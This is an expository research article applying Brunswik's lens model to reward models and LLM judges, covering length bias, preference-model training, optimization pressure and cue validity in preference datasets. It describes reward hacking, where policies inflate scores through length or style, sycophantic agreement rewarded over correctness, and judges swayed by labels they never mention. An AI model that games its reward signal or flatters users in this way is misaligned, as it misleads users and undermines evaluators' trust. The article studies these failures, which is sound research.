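# Cue Validity and Cue Utilization in Reward Models under Optimization Pressure

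## Reward models, judges and the lens model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train other language models. They also use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to do the scoring. Both infer quality from features of the text, such as its length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user. These features earn high scores because they accompanied good answers in the training data, but they can still earn high scores when the answers are poor. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separately measures how well such a feature predicts quality and how heavily a judge relies on it.

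Length is the standard example. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Annotators had chosen the longer answer in only 55.7 percent of the pairs, yet across sets of eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. They then trained a language model to score well, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. Among answers of similar length before and after training, only about 2 percent of the total gain in score remained.

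The sample answers show what the extra tokens were. When asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the model before training replied with one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it added the discomfort of moving, the danger of falling, personal habit and certain medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of comfort. Not every change was padding. When asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups before training, and iron nails and aluminum nails after, though it then went on for a paragraph. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but length is still a problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists style, and length above all, as the most common form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality it is supposed to track.

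### Brunswik's lens

Someone buying a used car cannot see the state of the engine, so they guess it from the mileage, the paint, the service book and the seller's manner. In the vocabulary of *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues), the state of the engine is the criterion, the visible signs are cues, and the guess is the judgment. The cues stand between buyer and engine like a lens. Each cue is fallible, since a car with low mileage may still have a bad engine. Cues also overlap, because careful owners tend to both wash and service their cars. Good paint and a full service book therefore tend to appear together, and it can be hard to tell which one swayed the buyer.

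Ecological validity is how well a cue predicts the criterion. Utilization is how strongly the judgments depend on the cue. Achievement is how well the judgments track the criterion, usually measured as a correlation over many cases. The lens model equation connects achievement to the two sides of the lens. Because the model describes the environment and the judge in the same terms, one can compare them to investigate why a judgment was bad. The cues may have been poor, or the buyer may have ignored good ones. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the original image of the lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider; Brunswik contributed the measurement.

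Most researchers now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely a laboratory task resembles life outside the laboratory. Brunswik used it for a property of a cue, and his followers have objected to the newer use. In his sense, a cue's validity also depends on the population. Shiny paint may help predict the engine's condition among cars that private owners sell, but not on a lot where the dealer polishes every car. Similarly, the validity of length as a cue is specific to a particular set of questions and answers.

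Papers also report cue validity on different scales. Some use a correlation, on which a useless cue scores 0, and others use a probability, on which a useless cue scores 50 percent in a choice between two answers. WebGPT's 55.7 percent is a probability, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11 between being the longer answer of a pair and being the chosen one. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.72, which comes from sets of eight sampled answers and accounts for how much longer each one is, but the contrast is large enough to raise the question of why the reward model relied so heavily on length.

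### Training a reward model

Training starts with pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns scores into the probability of that pick:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, the developer takes an existing language model and attaches a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. Training then adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

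loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is large where the model scores the rejected response higher and close to zero where it already agrees firmly with the annotator.

Suppose length is a weak cue. Every pair has one short answer and one long one, with nothing else to tell them apart, and annotators choose the long one 55.7 percent of the time. The best-fitting reward model would score long answers 0.23 higher than short ones, because sigmoid(0.23) is 0.557. The annotators may have liked length, or the longer answers may have contained more of what they were looking for. The loss is the same either way because it depends on which response won, not on why, so any feature that helps predict the winner can gain weight.

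An LLM judge is not fitted to the comparisons at hand. The user writes instructions, pastes in the question and one or two responses, and asks for a grade or a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the model to be impartial and not to let the length of the responses influence it. The judge's reliance on a cue therefore comes from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Unlike a scalar reward model, it can also explain its verdict. Lambert reports that LLM judges still tend to score below trained reward models on tests of reward models. Developers nevertheless use them to evaluate models and to produce preference data that would cost too much to collect from people.

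### From scores to optimization pressure

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling. A language model, called the policy, writes n responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each response, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A frozen copy from before training, the reference policy, serves as an anchor. The quantity to maximize, as Wang and colleagues give it, is the average score minus a penalty:

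average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. For a given prompt the best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The optimal policy is therefore the old one with each response's probability reweighted exponentially in its score. Actual training runs stop short of this optimum.

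The short and long answers above show how much β matters. Suppose the reference policy writes each kind half the time and long answers still lead by 0.23.

- With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the long answer 55.7 percent of the time, exactly the rate at which annotators chose it.
- With β = 0.12, it does so 87 percent of the time.
- With β = 0.04, it does so 99.7 percent of the time.

Singhal and colleagues used the last two values. Their rewards were on a different scale and their answers differed in more than length, so the percentages do not apply to their experiments, but the effect was in the same direction. On WebGPT, answers averaged 120 tokens at the stricter setting of 0.12 and 230 at 0.04.

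Best-of-n is cruder still, because it uses only the ranking of the rewards. In the same example, a lead of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.23. A short answer is selected only if all n samples are short, which happens one time in 16 for n = 4 and about one time in 65,000 for n = 16.

This is commonly called optimization pressure. It increases as n grows or β shrinks. When it is high enough, a feature only slightly preferred in the data appears in nearly all of the policy's outputs.

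### The lens over a language model's answers

With these pieces, the lens model applies fairly directly to this setting. The last column shows Singhal and colleagues' figures for WebGPT.

| Part of the lens | Counterpart here | Length in WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | True quality of a response, or a label standing in for it | The annotator's choice, as a stand-in |
| Cue | An observable feature of the response | Number of tokens |
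| Judgment | The reward model's score or the LLM judge's verdict | The reward model's score |
| Ecological validity | How well the cue predicts the criterion in a given population of responses | Annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs |
| Utilization | How strongly the scores depend on the cue | Correlation of 0.72 between length and score |
| Achievement | How well the scores track the criterion | 61.5% agreement with annotators' choices on held-out pairs |

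Brunswik's lens model has no counterpart to the policy. A language model in training writes the cues that the judge reads, and its training favors whichever cues raise the score. In weather forecasting, by contrast, the cues a forecaster uses have no effect on the weather.

### Two judges in line

The phrase "standing in" in the table leaves out a step. The reward model is trained on annotators' choices rather than on the criterion itself, and the annotators were also judging from cues. They usually could not verify an answer in full, so they went by how complete, clear and confident it looked. The lens model therefore applies twice, first to annotators judging quality and then to the reward model predicting their choices. If annotators mistake confidence for correctness, a reward model that copied them perfectly would make the same mistake, and its agreement with held-out choices would not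 reveal the error.

This arrangement has a precedent in a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, Brunswik's student, who applied the lens model to clinicians' judgments rather than perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount the study in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and their estimates correlated with the patients' IQ scores at a median of 0.47. Hammond then fitted a regression equation on four cues from the test to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients, and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other half. The predictions correlated with the clinicians' estimates at a median of 0.85. The equations modeled the clinicians well, even though the clinicians were only moderately good judges of intelligence. Some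 clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones, and an equation fitted to a clinician's estimates reproduces those errors.

A reward model can also add errors of its own, as seems to have happened in WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions were close to even on most training pairs, and that when it was confidently wrong about the annotator's choice, it had overwhelmingly picked the longer answer. The annotators' slight preference for longer answers does not account for this, so much of the reliance on length arose in the reward model.

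The first lens assumes that annotators are judging something that exists apart from their choice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the evidence model, which suits questions such as whether a medical answer is correct. In the paper's authority model, annotators have their own authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide what a system should output. Their choice is then the criterion, so there is little for them to misjudge. Annotators can also act as an extension of the designers, in which case the criterion is what the designers would have said. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators answer without having any underlying preference. Some labels therefore carry no signal under any of the three models, but the training loss counts them like the rest.

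An LLM judge now often replaces the annotators, in which case the first lens also belongs to a model. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward signal then inherits the judge's blind spots and stylistic biases.

### The lens under other names

Few papers explicitly apply the lens model to language-model judges. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) does so for models asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI. It divides the judge's side into two lenses, one for how cues enter the model's internal states and one for how the model derives an answer from those states. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. In one training experiment, 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts improved a model's answers on newspaper and textbook writing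 but pushed them below chance on chat messages. The cues that indicated AI writing in the news indicated human writing in the chats, so their validity depended on the population of texts.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use the method to compare language models with institutions. They coded 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights on 45 yes-or-no cues, estimated the weight of each cue in the court's decisions and in those of ten models, and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. The similarities ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. This measure is close to matching in the lens model literature, but matching correlates the predictions that two sets of weights produce, not the weights themselves. The criterion is what the court decided, which may differ from what it should have decided.

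Far more papers measure one part of the lens and call it reliance, skew, bias or a shortcut. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small network to reproduce a reward model's scores from response length alone. This measures the utilization of length and allows for a nonlinear relationship between length and score. *The Silent Judge* (2025) measures utilization by intervention. It attaches labels to two responses, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swaps the labels and records how the verdicts shift. The judges consistently favored the response with the newer date, and their written explanations never mentioned the date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same kind of susceptibility across six judge models and a wider range of labels, with larger shifts on creative writing than on factual questions. The labels in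 these two papers are not part of the response itself, but the same method works for a feature of the text if that feature can be changed without altering the rest.

None of these last three measurements needs a criterion. Dhami and Mumpower note that most studies of human judgment likewise describe how a judge weighs the cues without measuring how well the cues predict the criterion. This is enough to show that a judge relies on length. Whether it relies on length too much depends on how often the longer answer is better, and calling the reliance a "bias" tends to assume that it is excessive.

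## The lens model equation, with a worked example

The lens model equation splits achievement into parts that distinguish weak cues from badly weighted ones, and both from scores that depend on something else. Hammond, Hursch and Todd brought it into the study of clinical judgment in 1964. Later that year, Tucker's *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* gave it the simpler form that researchers still use.

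### Two regressions on the same cues

Take a set of responses and record the cues, the criterion and the judge's score for each one. A linear regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the criterion, meaning that the average squared error is as small as it can be. A second regression does the same for the judge's scores:

Y_e = β_e1·X_1 + … + β_ek·X_k + u_e

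Y_s = β_s1·X_1 + … + β_sk·X_k + u_s

X_1 to X_k are the cues. Y_e is the criterion (e for environment) and Y_s is the judgment (s for subject, the psychologists' word for the person judging). The weighted sums Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s are the criterion and the judgment as predicted from the cues. The residuals u_e and u_s are what remains of Y_e and Y_s after subtracting those predictions.

Now rescale all the variables to mean 0 and variance 1, which changes no correlation. Achievement, r_a, is then the average of the product Y_e·Y_s. Each factor is a prediction plus a residual, so multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them multiply a prediction by a residual. These average to zero, because least-squares regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression. (This is why both regressions must use the same cues.) What remains is:

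r_a = average of Ŷ_e·Ŷ_s + average of u_e·u_s

For variables with mean zero, the average product is their correlation times their two standard deviations. The cues account for a share R_e² of the criterion's variance, so Ŷ_e has standard deviation R_e and u_e has standard deviation sqrt(1 − R_e²). The judge's side works the same way with R_s. Substituting gives the lens model equation:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · sqrt(1 − R_e²) · sqrt(1 − R_s²)

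- R_e, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the listed cues.
- R_s, consistency, is the same thing for the judge's scores.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two predictions, Ŷ_e and Ŷ_s. It equals 1 when the judge's weights stand in the same proportions as the criterion's.
- C, residual agreement, is the correlation between the two residuals.

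The equation is an identity, so it holds for any judge on the cases used to fit the regressions, however the judge produces its scores. It therefore cannot be evidence that the judge adds up weighted cues.

Dhami and Mumpower describe the equation's first use, a reanalysis by Hammond, Hursch and Todd. In the original experiment, three groups of clinicians with different amounts of training predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. The original investigator had concluded that performance did not improve with experience. The reanalysis found that the groups had similar R_s and C but different G, with the more sophisticated clinicians weighting the cues more closely in line with the cues' validities. It also put R_e at 0.79, which is probably too high, because with ten cues and only 30 cases, even random cues would explain about a third of the variance on average. Fitting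 dozens of text features to a few hundred scored responses carries the same risk of overstating the fit.

### A judge that overweights length

Suppose responses vary on two cues, evidence of correctness (such as correct working or a source that supports the claim) and length. Both are standardized and, for now, uncorrelated. The criterion is true quality, with a weight of 0.6 on evidence and 0.2 on length. The judge gives each cue a weight of 0.5. Quality and score both have variance 1, and C is 0.

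With uncorrelated cues, the explained variance is just the sum of the squared weights:

R_e = sqrt(0.6² + 0.2²) = sqrt(0.40) = 0.63

R_s = sqrt(0.5² + 0.5²) = sqrt(0.50) = 0.71

The average product of the two predictions is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives matching:

G = 0.40 / (0.63 × 0.71) = 0.89

Since C is 0, achievement is 0.89 × 0.63 × 0.71 = 0.40.

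The matching index G is high, at 0.89, even though the judge weights length and evidence equally. This is because both sets of weights are positive, and any two sets of positive weights agree on the many responses that are strong or weak on both cues. They can still disagree when a response is strong on only one cue. A response that is one standard deviation above average in evidence and average in length has a predicted quality of 0.6, while one that is a standard deviation above average in length and average in evidence has a predicted quality of 0.2. The judge's predicted score is 0.5 for both.

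Changing one thing at a time shows where the achievement went.

| Judge | G | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Weights in the right proportions, same R_s | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Equal weights, no residual | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Right proportions, no residual | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Weight on length only, same R_s | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Correcting the weights gains 0.05, while removing the residual gains 0.17, so the excess weight on length looks like the smaller problem on this set of responses. That ranking holds only for the population of responses it comes from, and it can reverse once a policy starts optimizing for the judge's score.

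G is even less sensitive to mismatched weights when cues are correlated. If evidence and length correlate at 0.5, the same two sets of weights give a G of 0.96. At a correlation of 0.9, a judge that uses only length reaches 0.94, because long responses are then nearly always the well-supported ones. Correlation between cues also makes a cue's validity differ from its weight. At 0.5, length has a weight of 0.2 but correlates with quality at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. With only one listed cue, G is always 1 or −1 because both predictions are multiples of the same number, so an audit that records only length cannot measure matching.

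### How well people do

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task environments, from medical diagnosis to artificial learning tasks. Mean achievement was 0.55, mean matching was 0.81 (median 0.91), and mean C was only 0.05. The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments from 86 papers, and Dhami and Mumpower give its mean achievement as 0.56.

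These averages overstate how accurate everyday judgment is, because in 186 of the 259 environments people could learn the task over repeated trials, often with feedback. Those conditions differ from those of annotators who never find out whether the answer they picked was correct. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded all studies with feedback or learning and found lower mean achievement. Karelaia and Hogarth's figures are also lower for tasks without learning.

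| Source | r_a | G | R_e | R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, no learning | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| The two-cue judge above | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The 0.39 rises to 0.45 after correction for measurement error and similar artifacts. The invented judge is thus about as accurate as people working without feedback, though it has better weights and poorer cues.

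Matching was also lower in environments with more cues, averaging 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more. A written answer offers a reader far more than three cues. Experts had no better achievement than novices, and although they were more consistent once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the task, they did not match the task better.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Since R_s is usually well below 1, one can try discarding the residual by fitting the regression to a judge's past judgments and using its predictions in place of the judge's own judgments on new cases. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is different from the statistical resampling method of the same name. It requires no information about the criterion.

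Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when it succeeds. The equation's predictions are perfectly consistent with themselves, so setting R_s to 1 gives their achievement as G · R_e. The model therefore beats its judge when:

G · R_e · (1 − R_s) > C · sqrt(1 − R_e²) · sqrt(1 − R_s²)

The left side of the inequality is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from knowledge the equation misses. Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients as more or less psychotic, using the 11 scale scores of a personality questionnaire. The average clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.28, and the average model's at 0.31. The left side of the inequality was about 0.07 and the right side 0.05. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they came from.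 When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72 percent of the time.

The gain is usually modest. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, mean G · R_e was 0.64, compared with a mean achievement of 0.55, but they note that only a test on new cases can establish a model's validity. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found an average gain of 0.07 in studies without feedback, and the model did better in 42 of 52 tasks. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. Correcting a subset of the data for measurement error and other artifacts raised the estimate to 0.23, but that figure applies to an idealized study with perfect measurements.

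A reward model resembles such a model of its annotators because it gives the same answer every time, whereas a tired annotator might choose differently on the same pair the next day. But a reward model learns from many people, so Goldberg's results for pooled judgments are the closer comparison. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians had already removed most of the noise, so a model of the pooled ratings did no better than the ratings themselves (0.33 versus 0.35), though it did beat the typical clinician. Modeling also does not remove errors that the judges share.

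Goldberg also had no reason to consider optimization against his equations, because they scored profiles that were already on file. A reward model, however, is a fixed target for the policy in training. Purely random error in a judge lowers achievement, but it averages out over many judgments and gives the policy nothing to learn. A steady excess weight on length does not average out, so the policy can exploit it. Bootstrapping, which replaces the judge with its model, removes only the random error. In the two-cue example, it raises achievement from 0.40 to 0.57, but it also raises the correlation between length and score from 0.50 to 0.71.

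### Pairs instead of scores

For preference data, which comes in pairs, the natural unit is a difference. Subtract response B's cues from response A's, and do the same with the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = β_s1·(X_1A − X_1B) + … + β_sk·(X_kA − X_kB) + (u_sA − u_sB)

If a graded measure of quality is available, the criterion is the difference in quality between the two responses, and the lens model equation applies as before. The labels A and B are arbitrary, so each pair should be entered in both orders, which makes the mean of every difference zero. Differences also suit reward models better than raw scores do, because training leaves the offset between prompts arbitrary and subtraction removes it. If the two responses are independent draws for the same prompt, taking differences leaves the correlations within a prompt unchanged, and the worked example carries over with the same numbers.

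Usually, though, the judge only chooses between two responses. Achievement is then commonly reported as the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better response. If the differences between responses are normally distributed, this share is 1/2 + arcsin(r_a)/π. An r_a of 0.40 corresponds to 63 percent agreement, and the 0.57 of the judge's model corresponds to 69 percent. By the same formula, the WebGPT reward model's 61.5 percent agreement with annotators' choices would correspond to an r_a of about 0.35, if those choices are used as the measure of quality.

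One can also run the regressions with the better response coded as +1 and the worse as −1. The equation still holds, but a weighted sum cannot reproduce a jump from −1 to +1, and under the same normal assumption every correlation with the criterion is multiplied by 0.80. In the example, R_e falls from 0.63 to 0.50 and r_a from 0.40 to 0.32, while G stays at 0.89. If the judge's scores are also reduced to binary verdicts, r_a falls to 0.26 and C becomes about 0.01, although neither the judge nor the responses have changed. Figures from binary labels therefore need adjusting before they are compared with the human averages above.

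Logistic regression on the cue differences is a more natural model for choices, and it has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. But its predicted probabilities are not weighted sums of the cues, so the cross terms in the derivation need not vanish and the identity is no longer exact. We can still get a usable version of G by comparing the two sets of fitted log-odds. *Alternative lens model equations for dichotomous judgments about dichotomous criteria*, by Hamm and Yang, covers the case where judgment and criterion are both two-valued.

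### What the listed cues leave out

A reward model with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score. Its R_s can still be far below 1, because R_s measures how well a weighted sum of the listed cues predicts the scores. Dhami and Mumpower report that Hammond and his colleagues later distinguished R_s, which they called "cognitive control", from "consistency" across repeated judgments of identical cases. Human judges usually fall short of 1 on both measures, while a reward model usually falls short only on R_s.

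The shortfall has two sources. The network may respond to features that nobody listed, such as tone or a factual claim, or it may use a listed cue nonlinearly. Suppose its scores peak at average length and fall off equally on either side. Length then determines the score completely, yet if lengths are spread symmetrically around the average, the correlation between length and score is zero and so is R_s. Adding squared length to the list of cues would bring R_s up to 1. Interactions also lower R_s, for instance if length affects the score of an essay but not of a line of code. Karelaia and Hogarth make the related criticism of lens model studies in general that a single set of weights cannot describe a judge who relies on different cues in different cases.

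C indicates whether the part left out is useful. It is small in most studies of people, but the judges in those studies often work from a short table of numbers. Mean C was 0.13 where judges had to pick up the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges who picked up their own cues were using information that the investigators had not included. A neural network reading a whole response similarly has to pick up the cues itself.

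In the two-cue example, a C of 0.30 would add 0.16 to achievement and bring it to 0.56. That is roughly the break-even point in Goldberg's inequality. With a larger C, replacing the network with a two-cue equation would discard more knowledge than error. Dhami and Mumpower repeat the common statement that achievement cannot exceed R_e, but this is true only when C is zero or negligible. A judge whose scores equaled true quality would have an achievement of 1 even if the listed cues predicted quality poorly.

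A C of zero means something different for a network than for a person. Much of the unexplained residual in a person's judgments may come from inattention or fatigue. A deterministic reward model has neither, so its residual is a fixed function of the prompt and response. In the example, the residual accounts for half the variance of the scores and, because C is zero, does not correlate with quality. If the judge is a reward model, that half comes from properties of the text that nobody has listed, and a policy can learn to produce them. The regression cannot identify these properties, but researchers can also look inside the network, as Laubrock did.

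## Ecological validity: which cues predict the preferred response

A cue's ecological validity depends on the criterion as well as on the population of responses:

validity = corr_P(X, Y)

Here X is the cue, Y is the criterion and P is the population. The claim "length is a valid cue" is therefore incomplete without a stated criterion and population.

The validity of length as a cue ranges from almost zero to almost perfect across datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, so length barely predicts which response won. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and the answer intended to be better was the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs. Practicing lawyers picked the intended better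 answer 66.9 percent of the time, so length predicts their choices only moderately, even though it predicts the intended quality almost perfectly.

### Three criteria

Studies of preference data measure cue validity against three main criteria. The annotator's label is the cheapest, and reward models learn from it. Since the label is itself a judgment, a cue's validity for the label equals the annotators' utilization of that cue. An expert or "gold" rating takes longer and usually scores stated qualities separately. Checkable correctness compares the response with something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a known fact or the answer to a sum.

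People can prefer one answer while rating another as safer. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 blinded choices between medical answers from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, but the preferred answers were not reliably safer. A regression on length, clarity and completeness explained the choices slightly better than one on the accuracy and harmlessness ratings. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, though completeness is arguably more than that, since an answer that omits a warning sign is worse. The model with the highest preference score also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18 percent, though the models did not all answer the same cases.

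An expert rating is not automatically the better criterion either. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also scored the answers against detailed rubrics, and those scores put the better answer ahead in only 54.2 percent of comparisons, compared with 66.9 percent for direct choices. But a simple preference for longer answers would also have raised the direct-choice figure, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of length from that of substance.

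Agreement with the user can be a valid cue for the label and still mislead about correctness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade whether a user's claim was valid and how far each response went along with it. Among the pairs taken from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable response won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. By the grader's standard, the right reply to such a claim is to challenge it, so greater agreement predicted winning the vote but being less correct.

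Factual claims allow a cleaner test than moral claims, whose validity is partly the grader's opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, so every response that agreed with the user was wrong. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive response that agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The labels were wrong more often on questions where the annotators could not tell what was true, which are the questions where a developer would most like good labels.

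### Correlation, weight and effect

"Length predicts quality" can mean three things even after the criterion and population are fixed. Suppose half of 100 answers are thorough and half are sketchy. Regardless of length, 80 percent of the thorough answers are good, compared with 30 percent of the sketchy ones. But most thorough answers are long.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 32 good of 40 | 8 good of 10 |
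| Sketchy | 3 good of 10 | 12 good of 40 |
| All | 35 good of 50 (70%) | 20 good of 50 (40%) |

The simple correlation between length and quality is 0.30, so someone choosing by length alone would find more good answers among the long ones. In a regression that also includes thoroughness, the weight on length is zero, because within each row of the table the share of good answers is the same for long and short. The 0.30 is the product of the correlation between length and thoroughness (0.60) and the correlation between thoroughness and quality (0.50). Length also has no causal effect on quality, so if someone padded the 50 short answers, 20 of them would still be good.

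Here the weight of length matches the effect of padding only because thoroughness is also on the list of cues. If an investigator recorded only length, its weight would be 0.30, even though padding would still have no effect. The weight and the effect can even have opposite signs. Suppose padding does harm, so that thorough answers are good 85 percent of the time when short and 75 percent when long, while sketchy answers are good 35 percent of the time when short and 25 percent when long. Long answers are still good more often than short ones, at 65 percent against 45, because more of them are thorough, but padding any given answer makes it worse.

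Defining a causal effect of length also requires specifying what text is added. Repeating a paragraph, adding an unrelated one and adding a missing step all lengthen an answer, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Adding a missing step also makes the answer more thorough, so it does not change length alone.

Which of the three matters depends on how the cue is used. Correlation is enough to sort existing answers. Someone who writes longer answers hoping they will be better is relying on the causal effect of length, and a policy in training is in a similar position. Yet nearly all published figures on human preference data are correlations or regression weights.

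### Seven preference datasets

Researchers usually choose the cues in advance, so they can find only the ones they thought to list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) instead extracts the cues from the data. It converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild that difference from 32 features, with a limit of about four active features per pair on average. This restriction pushes each feature toward a single recognizable kind of difference.

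A language model next looks at five pairs where a feature is strong and describes what separates the two responses. To check the description, another model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those labels correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how a response's chance of winning varies with each feature. The regression controls for only one other cue, the difference in length, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any feature causes the choice.

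They ran this on seven datasets, separately for each. The table gives the largest effects in percentage points of win rate.

| Dataset | Source | Most preferred | Most dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Votes by users of a public site | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, four answers each | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
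| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful reply | Neutral, non-profane tone (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | Conversations about values with 21 models | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Comments, compared by upvotes | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Comparisons focused on safety | Essay-style answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
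| Tulu 3 | Preference mixture for training the Tulu 3 models | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal response (−34) |

Movva and colleagues predicted the labels in the first five datasets from the features alone. They scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data averaged 0.766. Averaged over datasets, the features recovered 67 percent of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84 percent of the gain from the full embeddings. Their share of the reward model's gain ranged from 93 percent on LMArena to 30 percent on HH-RLHF. A handful of nameable cues therefore accounts for most of what a reward model can learn from LMArena's votes, but not most of what it can learn from the labels Anthropic's crowdworkers gave in HH-RLHF.

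These figures have two limits. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the criterion is what people chose, and correctness had little chance to affect it. The descriptions also match the features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33 between a feature and the labels made from its description, so a cue called "uses informal language" may measure something slightly different.

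The same cue often predicts preference in one dataset and rejection in another. The researchers used a language model to mark the same set of general features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. An informal tone raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF and PRISM, and no other feature had a larger effect in PRISM. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena and hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. These reversals can't be attributed to taste alone, because the Reddit responses are comments written by people and the label is a count of upvotes, so the population of responses and the criterion both changed along with the judges. Pooling such datasets to train one reward model, which is common practice, can cancel out a cue's effect or give it the sign that more pairs support.

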